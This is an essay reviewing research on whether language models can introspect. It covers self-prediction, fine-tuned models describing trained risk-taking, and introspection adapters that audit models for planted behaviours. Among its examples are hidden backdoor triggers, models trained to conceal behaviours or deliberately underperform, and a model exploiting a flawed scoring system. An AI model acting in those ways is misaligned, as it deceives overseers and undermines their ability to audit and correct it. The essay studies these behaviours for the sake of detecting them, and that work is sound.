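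On complete test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two of these models tended to both succeed or both fail on a given question, about 80% of the time for factual questions and 75% for mathematics. If Gemma's activations showed that Gemma knew who wrote a certain novel, a classifier could use that private information in place of Llama's to predict that Llama knew it too, and usually be right.

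The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other models' did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5% and was absent for mathematics. It was near zero in the network's early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving its own memories of facts.

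Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers chose the questions. The outside classifiers learned from complete training sets, where "Gemma knows this" is a good sign that Llama does too. The test kept only questions on which the two models differ, so that sign was always misleading. Ashuach and colleagues had a good reason not to retrain the classifiers on these questions, since a classifier could then have succeeded just by predicting the opposite of Gemma's result for Llama. The mathematics result suggests that selection alone doesn't create a gap, because the researchers selected those questions in the same way. But selection may matter more for facts, where success depends on what each model happened to memorise.

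Even if the whole advantage is real, the experimenters' classifier found it by reading the models' activations, and the models themselves reported nothing. The study gives modest evidence that a model's activations contain information about its own abilities that its peers' activations lack. A model with privileged access could use this information, but the study doesn't show whether models do so when they describe themselves. The abilities it tested were also factual knowledge, such as who wrote a novel, rather than motives.

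None of these studies combined outside predictors closely related to the target model, the same training for every predictor, and questions about the model itself. Similarity also doesn't guarantee that a model will have an advantage in predicting itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the answer, did no better on themselves than on each other. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) bases its outside view on how other models actually behave, and presents this as a stronger control than an imitator trained on a limited number of answers.

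### What a perfect copy would show

An exact copy of Llama would predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, whether or not Llama has privileged access to its own states, so a tie between them isn't evidence either way. If Llama does have access, the copy may be consulting its own states and relying on Llama's being the same. Similarly, if two people had identical bodies and had eaten identical meals, the first could correctly say that the second was hungry by noticing her own hunger, but the second person would still know of her own hunger in a way that strangers don't. Alternatively, neither model may be consulting its states, and they would still tie because identical models make the same guesses.

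The self-prediction experiment already relied on copies in this sense, since the run that made the prediction shared only its weights with the run that gave the answer. Comşa and Shanahan note that even within one conversation, a language model can be seen as starting afresh at each turn with a transcript of the earlier turns. Any model could continue another's transcript as if it had been there from the start. They worry that a report about an earlier turn might then come from a different entity, so their examples keep the sentence and the verdict within a single response.

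When the customer in the opening example asks the shopping assistant why it recommended the headphones, the model answers by processing the conversation so far. A copy given the same conversation would compute the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, because the weights and the text determine them. The copy could therefore find anything about the cause of the recommendation that the assistant could find in its own states. This makes the copy a poor substitute for the outsider Aoki and colleagues have in mind, who has only the text.

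The stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* seems to lead to a different verdict, since a third party who owned Twin could match Llama's self-prediction with the same amount of computation (unless owning a copy counts as special knowledge). Oddly, publishing a model's weights could then end its introspection without changing anything inside it. The definition therefore seems wrong as a description of what a model can do, but it is sensible as advice about when to ask a model about itself, because anyone with a copy could run it and watch. It also captures what matters in practice, which Song and colleagues say was their aim.

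A copy of the model would be a useful comparison for any state that the text and weights don't determine. If experimenters alter the model's activations while it reads, a copy that reads the same text with its activations unaltered won't be in the resulting state. If the copy still describes that state as accurately as the model does, the model's report is not evidence of privileged access.

Similarity and access can sometimes be compatible explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that models predict themselves better than other models can predict them because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions. Similar models would then predict each other well because they have learned similar abstractions. On this reading, the results don't show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. Singh and colleagues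 accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but they deny that it would show introspection in their stronger sense, which requires a state that represents another state. They point out that a model judging whether a review is positive also uses its internal states, and nobody takes that as a sign that it is examining them.

The similarity objection still applies to the claim that a model's explanation is based on the particular state that produced its answer. A model may have learned its behaviour and its self-description separately, like the models trained to take risks. It could then describe itself more accurately than an outside observer could, even though its description never depended on the act it explains.

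Suppose the shopping assistant often picks whichever product is listed first, and says so when asked. It may say this because of a separate disposition to describe itself as favouring first-listed products, in which case it will say the same thing even when battery life decided the choice. If its explanation instead depends on what caused each choice, the explanation will change when the cause does. An outside model that closely resembled the assistant could match its accuracy in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change what drives the choice and see whether the explanation changes too.

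## Fine-tuned models that describe the tendencies trained into them

Fine-tuning lets experimenters change what drives a model's choices without telling it what they changed. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues trained models, mainly GPT-4o, on examples that displayed a tendency but never named it, then asked the models to describe themselves. The tendencies were taking risks, writing insecure code, steering a conversation towards a secret word, and behaving differently when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt.

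One training example offers a choice of two memes to post. Meme A is certain to get 100 likes, while meme B will get either 1,000 or none, and the model must reply with a single letter. The model learns to reply "B" if it is being trained to take risks and "A" if it is being trained to be cautious. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a forum post about a replication, reports a training set of 288 such questions. After training, the experimenters asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" A model trained to take risks answered "Risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes this exchange as evidence of self-knowledge.

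Cocola (2025) repeated the risk experiment in February 2025 on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. He told each model that it had been fine-tuned to have a certain attitude to such choices and asked it 100 times to name the attitude in one word. The risk-taking model's most frequent answer was "bold". He also trained models on bare lotteries, in which each option was a pair of payoffs with stated probabilities and the riskier option had both the highest and the lowest payoff. Those models also learned their preferences but described them much less clearly. Their most frequent answer was "optimistic", whichever preference they had learned.

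*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained to write code with security holes could say "The code I write is insecure". In the conversation game, Make Me Say, the model tries to get a partner who doesn't know about the game to say a word such as "ring". The model can't use the word itself, and it wins only if the partner also fails to work out what the target was. Of the four tendencies, this one is the most like a goal, because the model has to pursue the same aim over several turns.

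Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). With large adapters, Gemma 2 9B described itself as risk-seeking in every answer, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B described its code as insecure in 82% of answers. Gemma 2 27B identified its target word in 72% of answers when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". One question offered ten words, so a random guess would have been right 10% of the time. The researchers don't report how the models answered before fine-tuning. A model trained to steer people towards "ring" may also name that word only because the training made it more likely to come up.

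### Hidden triggers

Betley and colleagues gave other models a backdoor by training them to take risks only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appeared in the prompt. They also trained control models on data in which the trigger had no consistent connection to risk. The models with a backdoor were somewhat more likely than the controls to report having one, but by default they couldn't state what the trigger was.

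The forum replication on Google's Gemma 3 12B did not reproduce even the limited success. In its first version, the untrained model and the control reported a backdoor more often than any of the models that had one. When the replicators copied the original set-up more closely, the control reported a backdoor less often, but the untrained model reported one as often as the backdoored models did.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, also tested Gemma 3 12B. Their models followed the hidden rule almost perfectly on new examples but answered questions about it worse than the original model did. So a model can learn a conditional tendency thoroughly without learning to report it. However, a commenter from the original team pointed out that the replicators had first trained their models to be cautious whenever the trigger was absent.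 Backdoors sound unsafe, so this training may have taught the models to deny having one.

Even the successful cases involve tendencies that experimenters had made unusually strong and uniform. *Strangers to Themselves* compared what models said they would do with what they did in nine behavioural evaluations, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow self-predictions, but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

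### Three ways to arrive at the right answer

A model that chooses meme B and calls itself a risk-taker has described itself correctly. It might have arrived at that description in at least three ways.

A fine-tuned model may have access to its own disposition. Something in the model would register how it now makes decisions, and the model would base its self-description on that. If so, the description should track the disposition regardless of how the disposition arose, even without training examples. Two models that were trained on the same examples but ended up differing in boldness should also describe themselves differently.

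The model may instead be drawing an inference from its training. The 288 examples have something obvious in common, and the model may have learned the pattern and drawn the same conclusion as any reader would. If so, an outsider who saw the examples should do just as well. The ability should also extend to things other than the model itself, and an earlier experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, described by Cocola, shows that it does. They trained a model to predict distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", and the model could afterwards say which city it was. It had inferred an unstated fact from a set of examples without needing access to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* claims that describing a trained taste for risk requires privileged access, but the city experiment gives good reason to doubt this.

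Training may instead have shifted a general trait, such as boldness, that shapes both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself. Similarly, a drug might make a woman reckless and also make her describe herself as fearless. She would be right about herself, but she wouldn't have found out by examining her decisions. If this explanation is correct, training on risky choices should change answers to questions unrelated to the examples. It should also leave models poor at reporting a hidden trigger, since having a trigger is not really a general trait.

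Cocola found changes of this kind. After training on risky choices, GPT-4o became more likely to say that it preferred "alternative conspiracy media", though the training data never mentioned conspiracy theories. He also trained one model to take risks for 16 steps and then to avoid them for another 16. Its preference for risk and its broader change in character rose together until the training switched direction, then fell together. The pattern was again weaker with the bare lotteries, which had also produced the vaguest self-descriptions.

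Narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly harmful (emergent misalignment). *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models rated themselves as more harmful than they had before the training, and as less harmful again after further training corrected their behaviour. A shared trait would easily explain this. Privileged self-access would also explain it, as would inference if the models gave more weight to their recent training.

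The controls in the original experiments address other doubts. Training some models to be cautious shows that fine-tuning doesn't make every model call itself a risk-taker. Asking each question in several wordings reduces the chance that one odd phrasing produced the result. The unconnected trigger tests whether a model reports a backdoor just because it has often seen a strange phrase. But all three explanations predict that a cautious model will call itself cautious, so none of these controls can distinguish between them.

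### An outsider with the same examples

An obvious test of the inference explanation is to give an outside model the same training examples and ask it the same questions about the target. Neither Cocola nor the researchers who worked with open models did this, and none of them mentions such a comparison in the original study.

The best outsider would be a second copy of the original model, because a different model might do worse just by being less similar. Experimenters could rewrite the 288 examples in the third person, so that the copy learns that "Model M" was offered two memes and chose B, and then ask the copy about Model M's attitude to risk. They would also need to give the copy some choices of its own, to check that training on these descriptions hadn't made it risk-seeking too.

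I would expect a tie near 100%, because the pattern is so obvious, and we would learn little from it. A better test would use differences that can't be inferred from the examples. Suppose experimenters train ten copies on the same examples, changing only their random order, and find that the copies gamble in anywhere from 60% to 95% of new scenarios. An outsider that has seen only the examples has the same evidence about all ten copies, so it can't tell which are bolder. If the copies' ratings of their own boldness rise with their actual rates of gambling, the ratings contain information that isn't in the examples. This would be evidence that inference from the training examples doesn't fully explain the ratings. It wouldn't establish that the copies have access to their own tendencies, since a single trait might make a copy both gamble more and talk more boldly. To distinguish these explanations,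 experimenters have to look at the activations.

### One direction for choosing and describing

Bozoukov and colleagues asked how small a change to a model could produce an accurate self-description. A LoRA adapter of rank 1 adds to one of the model's weight matrices the product of a single column *b* and a single row *a*. When the layer receives an input *x*, its output changes by

(*a* · *x*) *b*, multiplied by a fixed scale.

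An adapter in one layer can move that layer's activations only backward or forward along *b*, by an amount that depends on the input.

The researchers compared such an adapter with a much larger one spread over all layers. They also tried replacing the adapter with a fixed vector added to the activations, a method called steering. They tested two vectors, one that was the direction in which the adapter had changed the activations most and one trained directly on the examples. The scores are the share of answers that described the trained tendency.

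| Trained tendency | Large adapter | Rank-1 adapter | Direction taken from adapter | Direction trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Target word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Target word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

A rank-1 adapter writes along only one direction, so it is not very surprising that a single direction can reproduce its effect. Wang and colleagues' result is more telling because their adapters had rank 64 and could have written along many directions. They compared an adapter's changes while Gemma 3 12B read a training question with its changes while the model read a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the changes lay along the same line. When they translated the direction for caution into the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering"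 and the Chinese for "reduce".

Wang and colleagues then trained vectors on the choices alone, and found that these also made the model describe itself correctly. They suggest that the model already had a general concept of risk or caution, which it used for many purposes, and that training pushed its activations towards that concept.

This favours the shared trait, although it doesn't exclude access. A commenter on the forum replication observed that if a model read its own disposition, changing the disposition would change the reading too. The replication's other results make access look less necessary. When the replicators reworded the questions to remove "you", so that they no longer asked about the model, the steered model's answers shifted by about as much as before. Steering also worked at roughly the same layers for choices and for self-descriptions. The replicators agreed that this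 was inconclusive, but a model whose general opinion of risk has changed doesn't need to consult its own dispositions to call itself a risk-taker.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is domain-specific. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B separately on risky choices and insecure code and found that the directions from the two domains were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Directions from one domain produced the correct self-description in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. The risk directions remained 92% to 100% effective after the researchers removed everything these shared with the code directions.

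The separate directions for risk and insecure code are good evidence against a single trait, such as general recklessness, behind both tendencies. They are weaker evidence about self-awareness, because they came from examples of behaviour and may represent the tendencies themselves rather than the model's awareness of them. A model with separate directions for the two tendencies could still have a general ability to read its own dispositions.

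### When steering separates reports from behaviour

A later experiment shows that a model's choices and self-descriptions need not change together even when both concern risk. In October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They measured behaviour with two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward at a growing risk of losing it. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities. They applied the same steering vector during the games and the questionnaires, and compared its effect with the spread of effects from random vectors of the same size.

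Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but behaviour in none of 40. Vectors derived from the model's own decisions in the games mainly changed behaviour. Their median effect was 42.1 times the random spread for behaviour and 1.8 times for self-reports, and the latter is within the range the researchers attribute to chance. Vectors derived from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game changed both, but they kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour once the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers could also make a model play more riskily while describing itself as more cautious, or the other way round, by combining a vector for behaviour with an opposed vector for self-reports. This worked for between 69% and 89% of the combinations.

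These results are evidence against privileged self-access, at least in small models. The researchers greatly changed the models' behavior, but the models' self-reports hardly changed. The results are also evidence against the idea that one general trait controls everything a model does and says about risk.

The conflict with Wang and colleagues may come from how specific the vectors were. Those derived from a model's decisions in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they seem to have captured habits of play rather than an attitude to risk. The 288 training questions covered memes, investments and galaxies, and the general concept was about the only thing a model could learn from all of them. Bare lotteries all share one format, so a model could learn a narrower rule, which would explain why Cocola's lottery models described themselves so vaguely. If this is right, fine-tuned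 models describe themselves well when training has taught them something broad enough to affect how they talk. They might not report a narrow motive, such as favouring whichever headphones come first in a list, even if it governed every choice.

I therefore think a shared trait best explains the risk results, though inference from training is still possible because nobody has tested an outsider. If the trait caused the report, "I am risk-seeking" could still count as introspection by Comşa and Shanahan's definition. But the report would then be evidence of the model's general character, and only indirectly of what led it to choose meme B.

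### Training one adapter to make many models report

The untrained ability is unreliable, so other researchers have tried to train it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 models, each to talk about a particular topic when given a secret code. One model talked about basketball whenever the user's message began with the right digits. They used 4,660 of these models to train a single LoRA adapter that made each model name its topic. On the other 100, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5. An outside model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 1.38 when guessing the topic from 20 of the model's ordinary answers.

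Much of that gap came from the hidden code. When the experimenters put the code in the questions, so that the model's answers displayed the behaviour, o4-mini did about as well as the adapter. The adapter had found information that ordinary conversations didn't show, but an outsider with better evidence could match it. An adapter trained to report topics was useless for summarising news stories on which a model had trained.

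Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours in *Introspection Adapters*. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and made 682 fine-tuned versions of it, each with a known planted behaviour from one of eight categories. The behaviours included always recommending the cheapest home, adding errors when asked to correct spelling, and playing down fire risks. Most of the main tests used an adapter trained on six of the categories.

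The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers attach the same new adapter to many of the models, ask each a general question such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and train the adapter to produce a first-person description of the planted behaviour. If *M* is the original model, Δᵢ the changes that planted behaviour *i*, and *A* the introspection adapter, training minimises

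−average of log *p*(correct description | question; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*).

Only *A* changes. The questions are general and the same adapter has to work with every model, so it can do well only if its answers depend on Δᵢ.

The second stage aims to reduce invented reports. The researchers apply the adapter to the 10% of models they held out from the first stage, and another language model scores each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then train the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over others that scored at least 2 points lower. This method, direct preference optimisation, improved accuracy on familiar and new kinds of behaviour.

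### How often the adapters are right

The main test used models from *AuditBench*, an earlier benchmark that some of the same researchers had helped to build. For that benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 worrying behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

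| Test | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models, any of ten guesses right | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests, any of five guesses right | 57.8% | none reported |
| Model trained to exploit a flawed scoring system, behaviours admitted out of 52 | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models trained to hide their abilities, share of answers claiming deliberate underperformance | 33.0% | 15.8% on similar models that did not hide them |
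| 2 behaviours present in the original model before adapter training, share of answers reporting them | 8–10% | 0% without the adapter |

These results are useful to an auditor. Among tools that inspect a model's internals, including models trained to translate another model's activations into words, the best reached 44% in the AuditBench test. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. But the investigator still failed in 41% of attempts, even with ten guesses allowed.

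The grading was also generous, since a prediction counted as correct if it named the right category of behaviour, even if it got important details wrong. For example, "I have issues with response length" would pass for a model whose answers were too long, although it doesn't say whether they were too long or too short. This is reasonable in an audit, where any warning is a reason to look further, but it is a low standard for knowing one's own motives.

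Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapters often report behaviours that aren't there. When attached to the original Llama model, the adapter said that the model had many of the behaviours from the adapter's own training set. The researchers don't give an overall rate for false reports, and the 15.8% in the table covers only one type. With the two models that hid their abilities, the adapter often detected something like deliberate failure but described it wrongly. It typically claimed that the model would answer one category of question incorrectly unless the user gave a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's training examples.

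### The model's own access or a trained reading

Shenoy and colleagues think their introspection adapters bring out an ability the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one constant vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. In another model, trained to attach safety warnings to its sentences, intermediate activations pointed to words about hazards and protective gear even without the adapter, but the signal faded before the last layers. The adapter strengthened the signal enough to reach the output.

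This suggests that the necessary information is easy to find, but not that the model was using it to describe itself. A model that is about to write about protective gear will have activations related to protective gear, whether or not it knows it has this habit. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. Singh and colleagues avoid models fine-tuned for introspection in their experiments because the training may install a mechanism for the task rather than reveal a general capacity.

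The adapters' errors look more like the result of learned inference than of privileged access. Their false reports, including the mistaken detail about passwords, come from their training set. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless behaviours in the training, correct reports for one group of harmful AuditBench behaviours fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because this biased the adapter towards reporting benign behaviours. Some of the training models never displayed their planted behaviour when tested, but the researchers still trained the adapter to report it. Leaving out a group of these models made little difference to the results. Still, the correct answer in training was always the behaviour the experimenters had tried to teach, whether or not it had become a disposition that drove the model's choices.

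In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this reliance on planted behaviours in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 sets of fine-tuning changes that other people had made to Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B for their own purposes. They measured how each set had affected the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, and trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither.

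On new models and new categories of harm, the standard adapter was right 47.0% of the time for Qwen and 43.6% for Gemma. Always giving the answer most common in training would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%, though the adapter was better at recognising the less common answers. An adapter designed to process the fine-tuning changes separately did better, at 56.3% and 51.9%.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the fine-tuned model's activations from outside, to predict the same labels. Averaged over several measures, the probes beat both kinds of adapter on new categories for familiar models, but when the models were also new, they beat the standard adapter and not the redesigned one. So an outsider with a trained probe could often extract about as much as the model could report with a trained adapter. Unlike a probe, an adapter can describe a change in words,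 which helps someone who doesn't know what to look for.

The adapters' reports depend on what is inside the model. For one analysis, Yoshida and colleagues selected ten pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier, and both correctly reported this in response to 50 differently worded questions. The models in each pair received identical text and had the same introspection adapter, so their opposite answers must have come from their different fine-tuning. Someone reading only the text couldn't have told the models apart, so by Aoki and colleagues' definition, the model and adapter together have privileged access to the change. The original model doesn't gain that access just because someone can add a part that reads it. Shenoy and colleagues say that future work would have to test whether their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

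The adapters are also better at naming behaviours than the motive behind them. The model that exploited a flawed scoring system had learned dozens of habits that the system was supposed to reward, all to get a high score. With the adapter attached, it reported 16 of the habits, including one it had generalised to without direct training, but none of its answers to 100 questions stated that it was trying to get a high score.

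## Models that report how much each consideration weighed in their choices

A model can describe a taste for risk in one word, and a general shift in its character might be enough to produce that word. In May 2025, Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much more exact reports. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to weigh five features of an option in fixed proportions, and then asked the models to give those weights as numbers. The weights are close to what people ordinarily mean by a motive. If ceiling height has a large weight in a choice between flats, changing the ceiling height will often change the choice.

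### Instilling the weights and asking for them

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom always made the same kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, with a negative weight meaning that the character preferred less of that feature. The character chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, using examples that did not include the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, so a model could not guess his preferences from general knowledge about homes.

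To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave each one 50 new choices per character, every choice in its own conversation. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict which option the model picks. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between options A and B on feature *i*, divided by that feature's range, the regression fits

log-odds of choosing A = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₅*d*₅.

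The fitted values are the model's learned weights, which can differ from the target weights that the researchers drew.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options, told it to imagine being the character, and asked how heavily it believed it had weighted each feature "while making your decision". The model had to answer with five numbers from −100 to 100 and leave out the decision, so it had no written choice to interpret. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character.

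### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model chooses between two flats that differ in three features, each scored from 0 (the lowest value on offer) to 1 (the highest).

| Invented figures | Floor area | Ceiling height | Daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | −60 | 80 | 20 |
| Flat A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Flat B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weight the model reports | 0 | 50 | −30 |

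Flat A scores (−60 × 0.8) + (80 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.7) = −18, and flat B scores (−60 × 0.2) + (80 × 0.7) + (20 × 0.3) = 50. The model picks flat B, although it is smaller and darker.

The correlation between the reported and learned weights is 0.55, about what GPT-4o achieved in the real experiment before any training in self-report. The report correctly gives ceiling height the most weight, but it misses the negative weight on size and gives daylight a negative weight when the learned one is positive. Adding a constant to all the reported weights doesn't change the correlation, so a report of 0, 70 and 40 would correlate perfectly with the learned weights and still miss the negative weight on size. Three weights are too few for a stable correlation, so the researchers pooled all 500.

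### How accurate the reports were

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reports with learned weights, before training in self-report | .54 | .50 |
| Reports with learned weights, after training in self-report | .74 | .75 |
| Reports on preferences nobody instilled, before | .46 | .40 |
| Reports on preferences nobody instilled, after | .71 | .70 |
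| Original model's reports with fine-tuned model's learned weights | .10 | −.01 |

Before any training in self-report, the models' reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their learned weights (measured by the squared correlation). In the second round of training, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. After this training, the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation.

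This training treated the target weights, not the learned ones, as the correct answers. Plunkett and colleagues suspected that a model's departures from its targets came from common sense, such as a lingering preference for larger condos, and they didn't want to reward the models for reporting it. That was reasonable, but it meant the training taught them to report the weights the experimenters had tried to instil, even where the models' choices reflected different ones.

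The improvement carried over to preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers introduced 100 new characters and had the models choose for them without further preference training, for example between breakfast cereals on behalf of Jean Valjean. Training on the original characters' weights made the models considerably more accurate about how they were choosing for the new ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use self-reports, since most of a model's preferences don't come from an experimenter. But it is weaker evidence of privileged access, because general knowledge can help a model explain these choices, unlike those based on instilled preferences. If a model picks Valjean's cereal by common sense, it can explain the choice the same way, and another model might do so equally well. The study doesn't report that comparison.

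### Training examples as evidence

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature on self-report. The researchers used random weights and separate conversations, and they also asked the original models the same questions. The original models' reports were almost uncorrelated with the fine-tuned models' weights, so leftover common-sense preferences can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

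None of these controls rules out third-person inference from the training examples, since fifty of Macbeth's choices are good evidence of how he weighs each consideration. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models introspect, and that the fine-tuning may, as a side effect, have disposed the models to report the weights correctly.

Inference could in principle produce more accurate reports than the models gave. An outsider who worked out the target weights perfectly from the training choices would give answers that correlated .84 with GPT-4o's learned weights and .87 with GPT-4o-mini's, because the learned weights matched the targets that closely. The models' own reports correlated only .74 and .75 with their learned weights, even after training.

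An outsider who can question the model doesn't need the training examples either. As Singh and colleagues point out, the researchers estimated the weights by regression on the model's choices, so the model has privileged access only compared with an observer limited to a single conversation. The regression can't be fairly compared with the model's reports, however, because its results are the standard for scoring them. Even a model with perfect access to its weights could only match the regression. The regression does show that outsiders can estimate the weights, and that an accurate report of them needn't come from a private source.

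It also matters for Song and colleagues' stricter definition, which takes the outsider's computation into account. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. They estimated each character's weights from only 16 choices, using the probabilities the model gave to the two options, and averaged 24 answers per character for the self-reports. The outsider's method was more accurate, and it also took less computation, because a choice is a single letter and a report is a list of five names and numbers.

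### A fair outside model

As with the risk experiments, a better comparison would be a second copy of the original model that reads the 50 choices and estimates the weights behind them. This copy would need the same practice in stating weights as the target model, because some of the improvement from .54 to .74 may have come from learning to use the scale. The experimenters would then score both models against the target's learned weights.

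The most informative cases would again be those where the target learned something different from what its examples showed. If Macbeth's choices imply a weight of 80 for ceiling height but the model learned 40, a careful reader of the examples should answer about 80, while a model with access to the weight it learned should answer about 40. The test is still imperfect, because an outsider that knows how common sense distorts training could predict some of these differences.

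A rough version of this test may be possible with data Plunkett and colleagues have already published. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were trained on the same 5,000 choices, so each can act as an outside model for the other. If GPT-4o's reports match GPT-4o-mini's learned weights as closely as they match its own, the reports give no evidence of privileged self-access. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

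*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of this kind in people. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine features, and then reported how much each feature had mattered. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and estimated how much each feature had mattered to that person, with a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate. For homes, their reports had an average correlation of .80 with the weights fitted to their choices, .17 higher than the observers' reports. For films, the average correlation was .57, which was .25 higher than the observers'.

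This result is more favourable to self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson's, and the observers had much better evidence than the bare summaries in the earlier study. The choosers might still have reasoned from private facts, such as knowing that they mind a small home less than most people do. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that observers who resembled a chooser in background were no more accurate about that person than other observers.

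Plunkett and colleagues remark that their trained models report weights about as accurately as people do. The accuracy figures are similar, but the case for privileged access in people depends on comparing them with observers, and the experiment on models did not include that comparison.

### Whether a report depends on the weights it describes

Two of the researchers, Morris and Plunkett (2025), later described a more general problem with their own method in a forum post, *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. They call it causal bypassing when training changes a model's behaviour and its self-description by separate paths. They think this matters in practice because a stored description may fail in unfamiliar situations, where a report that depends on the state it describes could remain accurate.

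Atkinson and colleagues looked for that dependence in October 2026, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of around .9 between learned and target weights. Only the largest learned to report its weights. A third of the way through one training run, its learned weights already correlated .82 with the targets, but its reports correlated only .25 with its learned weights. By the end, these correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain. Of two Gemma 4 models from Google, only the larger reported well, and it did so without the delay between learning the weights and reporting them.

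A model can have a motive, in the sense of a weight that governs its choices, long before it can report it. The delay seems to depend on where the model stores the preference. When the researchers removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, they found that the preferences lay five or six layers earlier in the checkpoint that reported well. They then took a 14-billion-parameter model that had reported poorly and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which made its reports much more accurate. Training only the later layers didn't help. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for describing things can use a preference only if it lies early enough in the network.

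The most direct test of bypassing used 32 pairs of small adapters. The two adapters in each pair learned the same new character, but one was built on the early checkpoint, which reported inaccurately, and the other on the late checkpoint, which reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, the parts that contributed most to one task also contributed more to the other.

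This is good evidence that choosing and reporting can share a cause, so bypassing isn't the whole explanation. But every accurate adapter was on the checkpoint with more training, and that training might have increased the overlap for some other reason. Among characters within the early checkpoint alone, overlap and accuracy were only weakly correlated (.197). Some accurate adapters also showed little overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be correct confabulators, which describe their preferences accurately through a process unconnected with their choices.

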